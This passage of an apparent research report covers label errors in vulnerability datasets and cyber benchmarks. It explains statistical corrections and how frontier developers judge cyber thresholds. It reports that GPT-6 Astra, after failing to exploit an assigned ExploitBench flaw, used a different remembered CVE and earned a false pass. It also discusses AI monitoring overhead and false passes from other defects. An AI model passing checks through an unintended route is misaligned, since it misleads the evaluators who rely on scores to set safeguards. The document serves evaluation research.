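The Firefox labels missed real flaws, but most errors in D2A, the dataset built from a static analysis tool's warnings, are false positives. Le and Babar (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, examined its labels for two projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. They checked 68 commits per project that were labeled as vulnerability fixes in D2A but not in public records. Only 32% in OpenSSL and 63% in FFmpeg were actually vulnerability fixes.

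Le and Babar then trained detectors on human labels, on D2A's labels, and on both. They tested every detector on files that people had labeled, because they consider D2A's labels too unreliable for testing. The table gives the average correlation between the detectors' answers and the human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last row combines their averages with the percentage gains they report.

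| Source of the "vulnerable" training labels | OpenSSL | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| D2A | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Both, after confident learning removed suspects from D2A | 0.70 | 0.82 |

For OpenSSL, the noisy labels alone gave better results than the human ones. People had labeled only 141 files as vulnerable, while D2A has 1,733. If 32% of those 1,733 are right, D2A has about 555 real examples, roughly four times as many as the human set. For FFmpeg, where the two sets were closer in their number of real examples, the human labels gave better results.

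Confident learning appears to work here, unlike on Firefox. But Le and Babar also checked 68 files per project that the best cleaned model had kept and 68 that it had removed, and their results point the other way:

| Really vulnerable | OpenSSL | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Among 68 files kept | 12 (18%) | 41 (60%) |
| Among 68 files removed | 10 (15%) | 47 (69%) |

Among the sampled files, real vulnerabilities made up nearly the same share of those the filter kept as of those it removed. If the filter could tell right labels from wrong ones, the share would be much larger among the files it kept. The samples are small, they cover one model per project, and Le and Babar counted a file as vulnerable only if the developers had mentioned a security fix. Even so, it is doubtful that the gain came from better labels.

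Another explanation is that the filter had learned from the human-labeled files and kept the D2A files that resembled them. The test files were also human-labeled, so the remaining training data more closely resembled the test data. This would fit the rise in precision and fall in recall. Le and Babar found that the wrongly removed files often contained unusual flaws or depended on code elsewhere, and advise against relying on these methods alone.

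Gains measured on uncorrected test labels are even harder to interpret. For example, Cheng and colleagues gained 2.4% in F1 on Big-Vul by starting with easy items. Nie and colleagues' average gain from cleaning was larger, at 10.4%, but differences between studies make such figures difficult to compare. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that need fewer labels, does not pool results because studies often report their label budgets and data splits incompletely.

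### From the observed score to the true one

An evaluator doesn't need to know which verdicts are wrong to correct a success rate. Two error rates are enough:

- a is the chance that a submission passes although it isn't a solution.
- b is the chance that a real solution fails.

Of the tasks that a model really solves, a share 1 − b passes. Of the others, a share a passes. Together they make up the observed score:

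observed = true × (1 − b) + (1 − true) × a

Solving for the true score gives

true = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI evaluations graded by a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from such evaluations and estimates the error rates from a calibration set of items that people have also graded.

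The CyberGym audit provides the numbers for a worked example. Ding and Wu traced the crash caused by each of GLM-5.3's final inputs and judged that the input triggered the recorded defect in 1,207 of the 1,507 tasks. Of those 1,207 tasks, 20 failed the differential check, while 99 of the other 300 passed it.

- a = 99 / 300 = 0.330
- b = 20 / 1,207 = 0.017
- observed = 1,286 / 1,507 = 0.853
- true = (0.853 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330 − 0.017) = 0.801

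The corrected score is 80.1%, which matches the audit's own count of 1,207 hits out of 1,507. The formula had to return that figure because the error rates came from the same tasks as the score, so the result is not new evidence about GLM-5.3. The formula is useful when an evaluator measures a and b on a sample and applies them to a much larger set of results.

The estimate depends on verdicts that nobody has independently validated. It also counts 15 inputs with insufficient evidence as misses, though ten of them had passed the check. If all 15 were hits, a would be 89/285, b would be 25/1,222, and the corrected score would rise to 81.1%.

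*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes real successes pass the check more often than failures do, which means that a + b must be below 1. As the sum approaches 1, the denominator shrinks and the correction magnifies sampling errors. For the CyberGym figures, the denominator is 0.653, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected score.

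If the observed score and a are both zero, the corrected score is zero no matter how many real successes the check misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a language model that graded transaction agents, reports this case and concludes that a reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data. The paper also warns against measuring error rates on a different unit from the score. On CyberGym, for example, an agent may test many inputs per task, but only the final one counts, so an error rate measured over all its inputs wouldn't fit a score based on tasks.

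### Why the error rates don't carry over to another model

It would be convenient to measure a and b once per benchmark and then correct every model's score with them. Applying GLM-5.3's error rates to an older result shows what can go wrong. The best agent in CyberGym's original 2025 tests scored 22% on a subset of the tasks, and the corrected score would be

(0.22 − 0.330) / 0.653 = −0.17

No agent solves −17% of its tasks. With these error rates, any observed score below 33% becomes negative.

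The reason is that *a* depends on how a model fails, and models fail in different ways. When GLM-5.3 failed, it usually still crashed the program through some other defect, and the check sometimes accepts such crashes. A weaker agent that produces no crash can't get a false pass, so its *a* may be close to zero.

The rate can also change as models improve, because the tasks they leave unsolved change. In GLM-5.3's run, another defect caused 3.7% of the passes in tasks where the audit found no inconsistency, but 40% of the passes in tasks whose description and patch both pointed to the wrong defect. Suppose a stronger model scores 95% and the few tasks it doesn't really solve are mostly of the second kind. With GLM-5.3's value of a, the corrected score is also 95%. If a is 0.70 for this model, the corrected score is 88%.

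*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the required condition judge invariance, meaning that the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's output. Researchers sometimes have to assume this without testing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. The researchers measured its error rates on pairs that involved AI reviews and applied them to pairs written entirely by people, which they call "a plausible but untested assumption". Assuming judge invariance is hard to defend for an automatic check in cybersecurity because models fail in different ways.

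### Combining a checked sample with all the scores

The alternative is to check a small random sample of each model's results. Used alone, such a sample wastes the automatic scores on all the other tasks. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both. In the simple form given in *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision rules, the estimate amounts to:

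estimate = average automatic score over all tasks + average of (expert verdict − automatic score) over the checked tasks

Suppose experts check 150 random tasks from the GLM-5.3 run, with these invented results:

| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the recorded defect | 122 | 2 |
| Did not trigger it | 10 | 16 |

The sample alone gives a true score of 124/150, or 82.7%. But 132 of the 150 tasks (88%) passed the automatic check, compared with 85.3% of all tasks, so the sample happens to contain too many tasks on which the model did well. Prediction-powered inference accounts for this by applying the correction from the sample to the score on all tasks. The experts found eight fewer successes than the check, so the correction is −8/150, or −5.3 points, and the estimate is 85.3 − 5.3 = 80.0%.

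The margin of error also shrinks, from about 6 points to about 4 at 95% confidence. The automatic check and the experts agree on most tasks, so the difference between their verdicts varies less than the verdicts themselves. To get the same margin from expert verdicts alone, the evaluator would need experts to review nearly twice as many tasks.

A poor automatic check would not help this much and could add noise. *PPI++* (2023) presents a more efficient version of the method. In this setting, it multiplies the automatic score by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 0 ignores the automatic check, and 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the automatic score is biased, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as the expert sample alone. In the CyberGym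 example, the best weight is a little over 0.8 and gives almost the same margin as a weight of 1.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about the system that supplies the automatic scores. On CyberGym, the differential check could be wrong far more often on some kinds of task than on others, and the estimate would still be right on average. However, the checked sample has to be a random selection of the same model's results on the same benchmark, not just its failures. The expert verdicts also have to be correct, because the method treats them as the truth and carries any error they share into the estimate.

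The sample must also be large enough to contain some disagreements. If experts check 40 tasks and agree with the automatic score on all of them, the correction and its margin of error, as usually calculated, are both zero. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit on the disagreement rate of about 7.5%.

An evaluator who doesn't assume constant error rates needs a new sample for each model. With or without that assumption, the correction applies only to the average. An evaluator could report that GLM-5.3 really solved about 80% of CyberGym and still not know, outside the checked sample, which of its 1,286 passes were false.

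## When the right label cannot be established

The corrections described so far need at least a sample of items whose true labels experts have established. For some items, experts can't establish the label however much time they have. A function may be safe in one program and unsafe in another, a patch may not show what flaw it fixed, and reading code can't prove that it has no flaws. A flaw that an AI model has just discovered has no stored label.

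### Functions that are unsafe only in some programs

`copy_name` is one example, since its safety depends on its callers. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* examined 151 functions that the researchers had confirmed as vulnerable, and found that in every case a reader would need to see other code to establish the flaw. One function, for example, divides by a number called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero, but its code doesn't show whether any caller can pass zero. About nine in ten of the flaws depended on the behaviour of another function or on the arguments that callers supplied.

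The researchers also examined 90 functions labeled secure, and for 82 of them they could imagine a reasonable program in which the function would be vulnerable. This is weaker evidence, because many C functions crash if a caller passes a bad memory address, and imagining a careless caller doesn't show a defect in the real program.

The result of zero out of 151 also reflects a strict standard. Chen and colleagues judged 60% of their DiverseVul sample correct, even though they accepted a label only if a reader could recognise the flaw within the function. Their standard was easier to meet because a reader can often recognise a suspicious gap from one function but usually can't prove that an attacker can use it. In `read_name`, for example, a reader can see that nothing compares the length with 64, but can't be certain that the function's callers haven't already rejected long messages.

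Of the 81 detection papers from leading venues that the researchers surveyed, 88% nevertheless define the task as judging a single function in isolation. High scores on this task don't show that the context outside the function was unnecessary. A simple classifier using only each function's word counts reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On Devign it reached 0.62 against 0.68, but on DiverseVul only 0.11 against 0.48.

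One remedy is to let a detector abstain, but it would have to abstain on almost all of these samples. Another is to supply the whole code base, which makes the question easier to answer but doesn't force the detector to use the extra code. The researchers also suggest asking the detector for the conditions under which a function is unsafe, or for a test that triggers the flaw. An evaluator can check those answers against the real program.

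### Patches that don't reveal the flaw

Even with the rest of the program available, it may be unclear what flaw a patch fixed. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MONO*, call a patch undecidable if the cause of the flaw can't be determined from the available source code. This meaning is weaker than the one in theoretical computer science, where the word describes questions that no general procedure can answer. A developer who remembers the problem, or a test on the right device, might still identify the cause.

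The researchers describe five patterns:

| What the source code doesn't settle | Example | Share of undecidable patches |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the system runs | The patch catches an error that could make a device restart endlessly | 33.3% |
| Unwritten rules of the program | The patch stops giving service accounts placeholder email addresses | 25.0% |
| Whether a precaution was necessary | The patch adds a bounds check to a video decoder, but the code doesn't show that the next function would read too far | 21.4% |
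| Facts recorded elsewhere | The patch checks a setting whose meaning depends on the network device | 10.7% |
| Whether the change fixed a flaw at all | The dataset kept only the cleanup part of a larger change | 9.5% |

Gao and colleagues estimated how common such patches are by running two language-model agents on 5,573 CVEs from MegaVul, another dataset mined from patches. One agent tried to trace the cause of each flaw and requested any code it was missing, and the other retrieved that code from the project. In up to eight rounds per CVE, the agents reached an explanation for 4,467 CVEs and failed on the other 1,106, or 19.8%. The researchers read 100 of these failures and judged 84 undecidable. Applying that share to all the failures gives their estimate of 16.7%, about one CVE in six.

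The sample size of 100 alone leaves a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is whether the agents gave up because of the patch or because of their own limits. In one case, a vague hint in the CVE description led them into a fruitless 13-step search, but without the hint they finished in two rounds. Experts confirmed only 42 of 50 explanations that the system had rated as highly confident, so some of the CVEs it counted as resolved may have undecidable patches.

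*VulValidate* left a similar share of labels undecided, 22%, even though its agents could run the code. The two figures come from different datasets and criteria, but both suggest that a well-equipped audit will fail to settle a substantial minority of mined labels.

Nobody has measured what happens to a detector when undecidable patches are removed from its training data. Gao and colleagues argue that such patches teach models to report flaws without evidence, which is plausible, but they leave the training experiment to future work. Their headline improvement of 15% comes from a different experiment, in which they gave 13 language models the same 1,128 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions with and without the additional code that the agents had collected. That code raised F1 by 3% to 15%, depending on the type of flaw. This result supports adding context, but the experiment did not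 test whether removing patches helps.

Deletion also changes what a test measures. The first two patterns include real flaws that appear only at run time or depend on a program's unwritten rules. A test without them could have cleaner labels and still measure a model's ability poorly, because it would cover only flaws that leave clear evidence in the source code.

### Why "not vulnerable" is harder to prove

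An input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but no number of harmless inputs can prove that a function has no flaws. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* therefore does not claim to have verified the functions labeled secure.

Some security questions have a decisive check. Nong and colleagues give the example of code-writing models that recommend software packages which don't exist. One study could check 576,000 samples against the public registry and count 205,474 distinct invented names. But no registry lists every vulnerability, and tests of a program's behaviour cover only the attacks they include. Such tests also can't establish whether code has certain problems, such as weak cryptography or a password written into it.

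Nong and colleagues call the records of a flaw an evidence ladder. These records, introduced at the start, range from a CWE class to a proof of concept. The table lists them from the weakest evidence to the strongest and adds what it takes to produce each one.

| Record | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as a CWE class | Almost everything about the code, and the classes overlap | Very little |
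| A function labeled "vulnerable" | Which statement is wrong, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether the label is right | Little if a program extracts it from a commit, but hundreds of expert hours for a dataset labeled by hand |
| A patch | Whether every changed line concerns security | More if people check it: in one project, only 25% of promising candidates proved to be security patches |
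| A test or proof of concept that runs | Whether other paths reach the same flaw | Security expertise and a working copy of the program: one benchmark started from 448 CVEs and kept 23 usable exploits |

Written explanations and execution traces also don't fit on the ladder. An explanation can help a reviewer understand a flaw, but it is still an assertion, and language models write most of the large collections. In one dataset, human experts consistently rated such explanations lower than a language model did. An execution trace records what a program or agent did, but someone still has to decide whether it was unsafe. In one study of coding agents, researchers had to label 500 steps by hand before they could build a detector.

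The strongest evidence is mostly used to test models rather than train them. Of the 93 datasets that Nong and colleagues examined closely, 24 consist mainly of tests, proofs of concept or exploits, and none of these is used for training. Models learn largely from labeled code, and only 14 of the 36 labeled-code datasets that the researchers could assess had independently checked labels. Of those 36, recent datasets were no better than older ones, since three of the eight published through 2023 had such labels and two of the seven published in 2026 did. These numbers are small, and the researchers chose the datasets deliberately rather than at random.

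### Estimating labels from agreement alone

When nobody can establish the truth, an evaluator can ask several annotators and study how often they agree. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, uses those answers to estimate both the labels and the accuracy of each annotator. It works as follows:

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional labels. This produces an error table for each annotator and an estimate of how common each class is.
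3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each label, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

For three annotators A, B and C, the third step gives each class k the weight

weight(k) = π_k × C_A(k, a) × C_B(k, b) × C_C(k, c)

where π_k is the share of items in class k, a, b and c are the three answers, and C_A(k, a) is the chance that A answers a when the true class is k. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns it into a probability. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the annotators make their mistakes independently within each class.

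A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three people judge 100 functions, half of them vulnerable, and each person is equally accurate on both classes. A and B agree on 77 functions, A and C on 68, and B and C on 62. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if A is right with probability p_A and B with probability p_B,

agreement = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

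This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_A − 1) × (2p_B − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.54 for A and B, 0.36 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. For A, this gives

2p_A − 1 = √(0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24) = 0.9

so A is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, although nobody has looked at a single true label.

Suppose A calls a function vulnerable while B and C call it safe. The weight for "vulnerable" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0285, and the weight for "not vulnerable" is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.0140. Under the model, the function therefore has a 67% probability of being vulnerable, whereas a majority vote would label it safe.

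The agreement rates would be the same if the three annotators were right 5%, 20% and 30% of the time and every label were reversed. The usual solution is to assume that annotators do better than chance.

### When annotators share their mistakes

Now replace B and C with two language models that learned from much of the same data. Each is right about 70 of the 100 functions, and A, a human expert, is still right about 95. The models would agree on 58 functions if their errors were independent. Instead they agree on 90, because they make the same mistake on 25. Each model agrees with the expert on 68. The Dawid–Skene model reaches these estimates:

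| Annotator | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 95% | 70% |
| First language model | 70% | 95% |
| Second language model | 70% | 95% |

The method almost exactly swaps the reliability of the expert and the two models. When the expert contradicts both models, it gives the models' answer a probability of over 99%, but the expert is right in 88% of those cases.

More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight combinations of answers, which give seven independent frequencies. The full model also has seven unknowns: the share of vulnerable items and two error rates per annotator. It can match these frequencies perfectly even when its estimates are wrong, so the fit can't test the assumption that annotators err independently. A fourth annotator makes a test possible, but helps little if that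 annotator makes the same mistakes as the others.

With only two annotators, the model needs outside information even if their errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language models' answers in this way and started the estimates from 400 human annotations.

The concern about shared errors also arises outside security. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on checking compliance with accounting standards, notes that language models with shared training data violate the assumption that errors are independent. It cites a finding by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can reverse which label is best.

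*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene, or the related method GLAD, when models agree poorly (kappa below 0.4). That is sensible if their mistakes differ. But the two models in the example have a kappa of 0.8, so high agreement is no reason to trust them. GLAD adds a difficulty score for each item, but an item can be difficult without every model giving the same wrong answer.

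Errors in vulnerability labels can be correlated even when the annotators have nothing in common. Three people who see `copy_name` without its callers all lack the same information, and may well all call it safe.

A model and the stored labels can also be wrong in the same way, and an audit of only their disagreements will miss those errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found that a dataset's annotators were wrong in 13 of the 31 cases where GPT-4o contradicted them. The researchers still considered it premature to raise the model's accuracy score to 91%, because they hadn't checked the cases where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed.

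### Reporting a range

If an evaluator can't establish the error rates, the honest result is a range. Suppose a model's observed score is 80%. The evaluator is prepared to say only that an unsolved task passes with a chance of 0% to 10%, and that a real solution fails with a chance of 0% to 5%. Putting the extreme values into the Rogan–Gladen formula from the previous section gives:

| False-pass chance | False-fail chance | True score |
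|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 77.8% |
| 0% | 5% | 84.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 82.4% |

The true score lies between 77.8% and 84.2%. The calculation does not make the middle of this range more likely than the ends, and the range does not include the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks.

Ranges also show which comparisons between models are reliable. A second model with an observed 84% would have a range of 82.2% to 88.4%, which overlaps the first model's range. The second model is better if the same error rates apply to both, whatever those rates are, but the first may be as good or better if the rates can differ.

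The result is only as reliable as the limits the evaluator chooses. GLM-5.3's estimated false-pass chance on CyberGym was 33%, far above the 10% assumed here. Using 33% as the upper limit lowers the bottom of the range from 77.8% to 70.1%.

When experts can't settle some of a test's labels, a model's accuracy should be calculated as a range. Suppose a test has 1,000 functions, experts can't settle the labels of 167, and a model is right about 700 of the other 833. Its accuracy is 70.0% if all its answers on the unsettled functions are wrong and 86.7% if they are all right. Leaving those functions out gives 84.0%, but that figure applies only to functions whose labels experts could settle.

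### Flaws that nobody knew about

A capable model may find a flaw that isn't in any dataset. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, tests for this by giving models real phones, databases and other systems with no planted flaws. Each task sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, but doesn't say how to reach it. A hidden string becomes visible only when the model reaches the goal, which proves that it succeeded. Graders don't have to decide whether a single function is vulnerable, because the test is whether the attack works on the whole system.

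Failure is much harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance whether a route exists. A task that no model solves may be too hard or impossible. Irregular estimates each task's difficulty beforehand and revises the estimate after seeing what models do. It also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a distinctive name on a phone. If that name turns up in the reasoning of a model that should have access only to the browser, the model has probably found a leak. Experts judge possible partial progress where automatic checks can't.

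Success loses its value as evidence over time, because newly found flaws become known after disclosure. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

For flaws found outside such a test, confirmation by the software's maintainers usually substitutes for a label. Maintainers know what the program should allow and how others use it, which someone reading a single function does not. Irregular has reported its first discoveries to the affected vendors, but its announcement doesn't say how many the vendors have confirmed.

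Confirming a flaw doesn't prove that an attack would work. Irregular notes that the faulty code may never run in the systems people use, or an attacker's input may not reach it. An official record doesn't prove this either. Gao and colleagues mention a CVE that several third parties dispute because the flaw existed only in unreleased development code. Another CVE, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, was issued for what they consider an ordinary bug fix.

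The confirmed flaws are also a selected group. A research team reports the findings it considers convincing, and active projects are more likely to reply than abandoned ones. Some maintainers may fix a flaw without calling it a vulnerability. Nong and colleagues cite evidence that publicly disclosed flaws differ from others. Models trained on patches linked from the National Vulnerability Database lost up to 90% of their F1 score when tested on security patches found elsewhere.

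An invented example shows how much the selection matters. An agent produces 200 suspected flaws, and the research team reports the 40 most convincing. Maintainers answer 30 of the reports, confirming 24 and rejecting six.

| Share confirmed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Of the reports that received an answer | 24 / 30 | 80% |
| Of all reports | 24 / 40 | 60% |
| Of all suspected flaws | 24 / 200 | 12% |

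A press release could truthfully say that maintainers confirmed 80% of the reports they answered. Even if every answer was right, the share of real flaws among all 200 reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%, because nobody has settled the other 170. The team could narrow that range by having experts examine a random sample of the 170, though the experts probably couldn't settle every report in it. None of this would show how many flaws the agent missed, since nobody knows how many the software contains.

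## How developers judge that a cyber threshold is reached, and where label noise enters

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish safety policies, but none of these policies defines a cybersecurity threshold as a benchmark score. People decide whether a model has reached the threshold by weighing evidence, so a wrong label can distort that evidence but can't determine the decision by itself.

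### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the other two companies' policies. In the table, a hardened target is a system with extra defences, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about.

| Policy | Cyber threshold |
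|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
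| Google DeepMind, uplift level | The model helps enough with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic | None |

Anterola and colleagues base the last row on two versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 2.2 listed sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but on this reading no test result would require it to add safeguards.

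OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and was still in use in November 2026, when The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* described a new model's Critical rating in the same terms. OpenAI has promised to revise the wording. The other two rows are less certain to be current. Google DeepMind's wording comes from September 2025, and the comparison, which dates from July 2026, cites version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy for biology but only version 3.0 for cybersecurity.

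The thresholds also differ in that OpenAI's depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Even OpenAI's wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls High "pretty vague" and Critical "extremely high".

OpenAI's procedure has three steps:

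1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. They report the results, and anything that affects how to read them, to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group concludes that the model has or hasn't reached the threshold, or asks for a deeper study, such as expert testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

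OpenAI's framework calls for a judgment on all the evidence, including how robust the test methods are, so a known labeling problem should count. OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound, because the same model might perform better with better tools. This accounts for scores that are too low, but not for false passes, which make scores too high.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

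OpenAI began planning for its High cybersecurity threshold before any of its models had reached it. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), its models' capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company then prepared as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High rather than Critical because the model couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in testing.

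On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the formal decision on 1 September, citing ExploitBench, a newer set of browser flaws, and expert assessments. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added more tests. Some of the percentages below come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays OpenAI's comparison table. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

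| Evidence | Astra's result | What plays the part of the label | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known V8 flaws | 100% | Automatic checks for 16 steps towards running an attacker's code | The model may use a different flaw that it remembers |
| Newer version, 20 V8 flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 39.0% | Checks on how far the exploit gets | The set is small, and other flaws may get credit |
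| SEC-Bench Pro, 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | A proof of concept and a verdict on its cause | The grader may name the wrong cause |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | 42.4% | A secret string and an AI judge's verdict that the exploit used the intended flaw | The judge may be mistaken |
| SRE-Bench, 262 compiled programs to analyze | 88.0% at the first attempt | Six objectives per program | One faulty objective fails a correct solution |
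| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 10 solved | A secret string | A failure may mean that no route exists |
| Expert assessment of a browser and an operating system | Working exploits for both | The exploit itself, validated by experts | The target may be weaker than the real product |

The perfect ExploitBench score is the least trustworthy of these results. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for one flaw, CVE-2023-6702, but failed to exploit it. It then recalled another flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code. This is a false pass because the task was meant to test the first flaw, and OpenAI warns that such contamination may have inflated the score.

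The scoring rule makes false passes more likely. A model gets five attempts per flaw and receives full credit if any of them ends in code execution. If each attempt at a task the model can't solve has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

OpenAI built the newer set because of this concern, using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored lower on it, but the drop doesn't measure the contamination. The newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI reports code-execution rates for them, while ExploitBench gives partial credit. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful. Sol scored 78.5% on the older set and 11.5% on the newer one, so Astra's score rose from 1.3 times Sol's to 3.4 times.

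Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in its exploits. A strict check for the intended flaw might reject such an exploit, although it is much stronger evidence of Critical capability than the exploit the task asked for.

SEC-Bench Pro's public grader runs each proof of concept on a vulnerable build, a patched build and the latest version to determine whether the intended source files caused the flaw. OpenAI found that the grader couldn't determine this accurately, which limited the score a model could reach. The company added a second AI agent that reviews the solver's work and tests whether repairing those files stops the proof of concept. OpenAI had used the public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, but it doesn't report how many verdicts changed.

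The expert assessments come closest to the wording of the threshold, but they also had an error. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their build lacked some of the released product's security features. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. If the experts had stopped at the first success, they would have recorded a false pass against a "hardened" target.

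On Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark of real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of OpenAI's experts, who used different targets and gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. The system card reports both findings without reconciling them.

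OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the company's account of its expert tests describes only two targets. Deciding whether the threshold has been reached depends less on the label errors found so far than on what counts as hardened and whether two targets, together with the other evidence, are enough.

### Early alarms and late ones

False passes can lead a developer to decide earlier that a model has reached a threshold, and false fails can delay that decision. If a developer ordered an expert review of any model that scored at least 80% on CyberGym, GLM-5.3's raw score of 85.3% would trigger the review. Its score would not trigger the review if passes counted only when they came from the intended flaw, because it would then be 78.8%. Ding and Wu did not propose this threshold, and no developer is known to use it.

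The two mistakes have different consequences. A developer that overestimates a model adds safeguards it didn't need. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Many Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI expected its safety checks to interrupt some legitimate security work after release. A developer that underestimates a model may release it without adequate safeguards even though it can attack hospitals or power grids.

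Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed threshold, and p the chance that the model really has reached the threshold. Adding safeguards is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability p that the model has reached the threshold exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. This is one justification for acting when a company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a dangerous level.

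Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold. The table shows how label errors change what a developer can conclude from a set of tests. All the rates are invented.

| | Accurate labels | More false fails | More false passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models over the threshold that the tests flag | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Models under the threshold that the tests flag | 10% | 10% | 30% |
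| Chance that a flagged model is over | 69% | 64% | 43% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is over | 2.7% | 7.7% | 3.4% |

A flagged model needs safeguards in all three cases. False passes triple the number of unnecessary alarms but don't change what the developer should do after either result. False fails raise an unflagged model's chance of being over the threshold to 7.7%, which is above the 4.8% limit, so the developer can no longer treat a low score as reassuring.

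OpenAI's procedure has a similar weakness. A high score can lead to expert testing that exposes a false pass. But if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. Nobody would then have a particular reason to look for false fails.

### Small test sets and nearly perfect scores

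The tests closest to real attacks tend to be small, because each target takes a lot of work to prepare. In a small set, one wrong verdict can move the score by several points.

| Test | Items | Effect of one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks | 10 | 10 points |
| ExploitBench, newer version | 20 | 5 points |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | 4.5 points |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 2.4 points |
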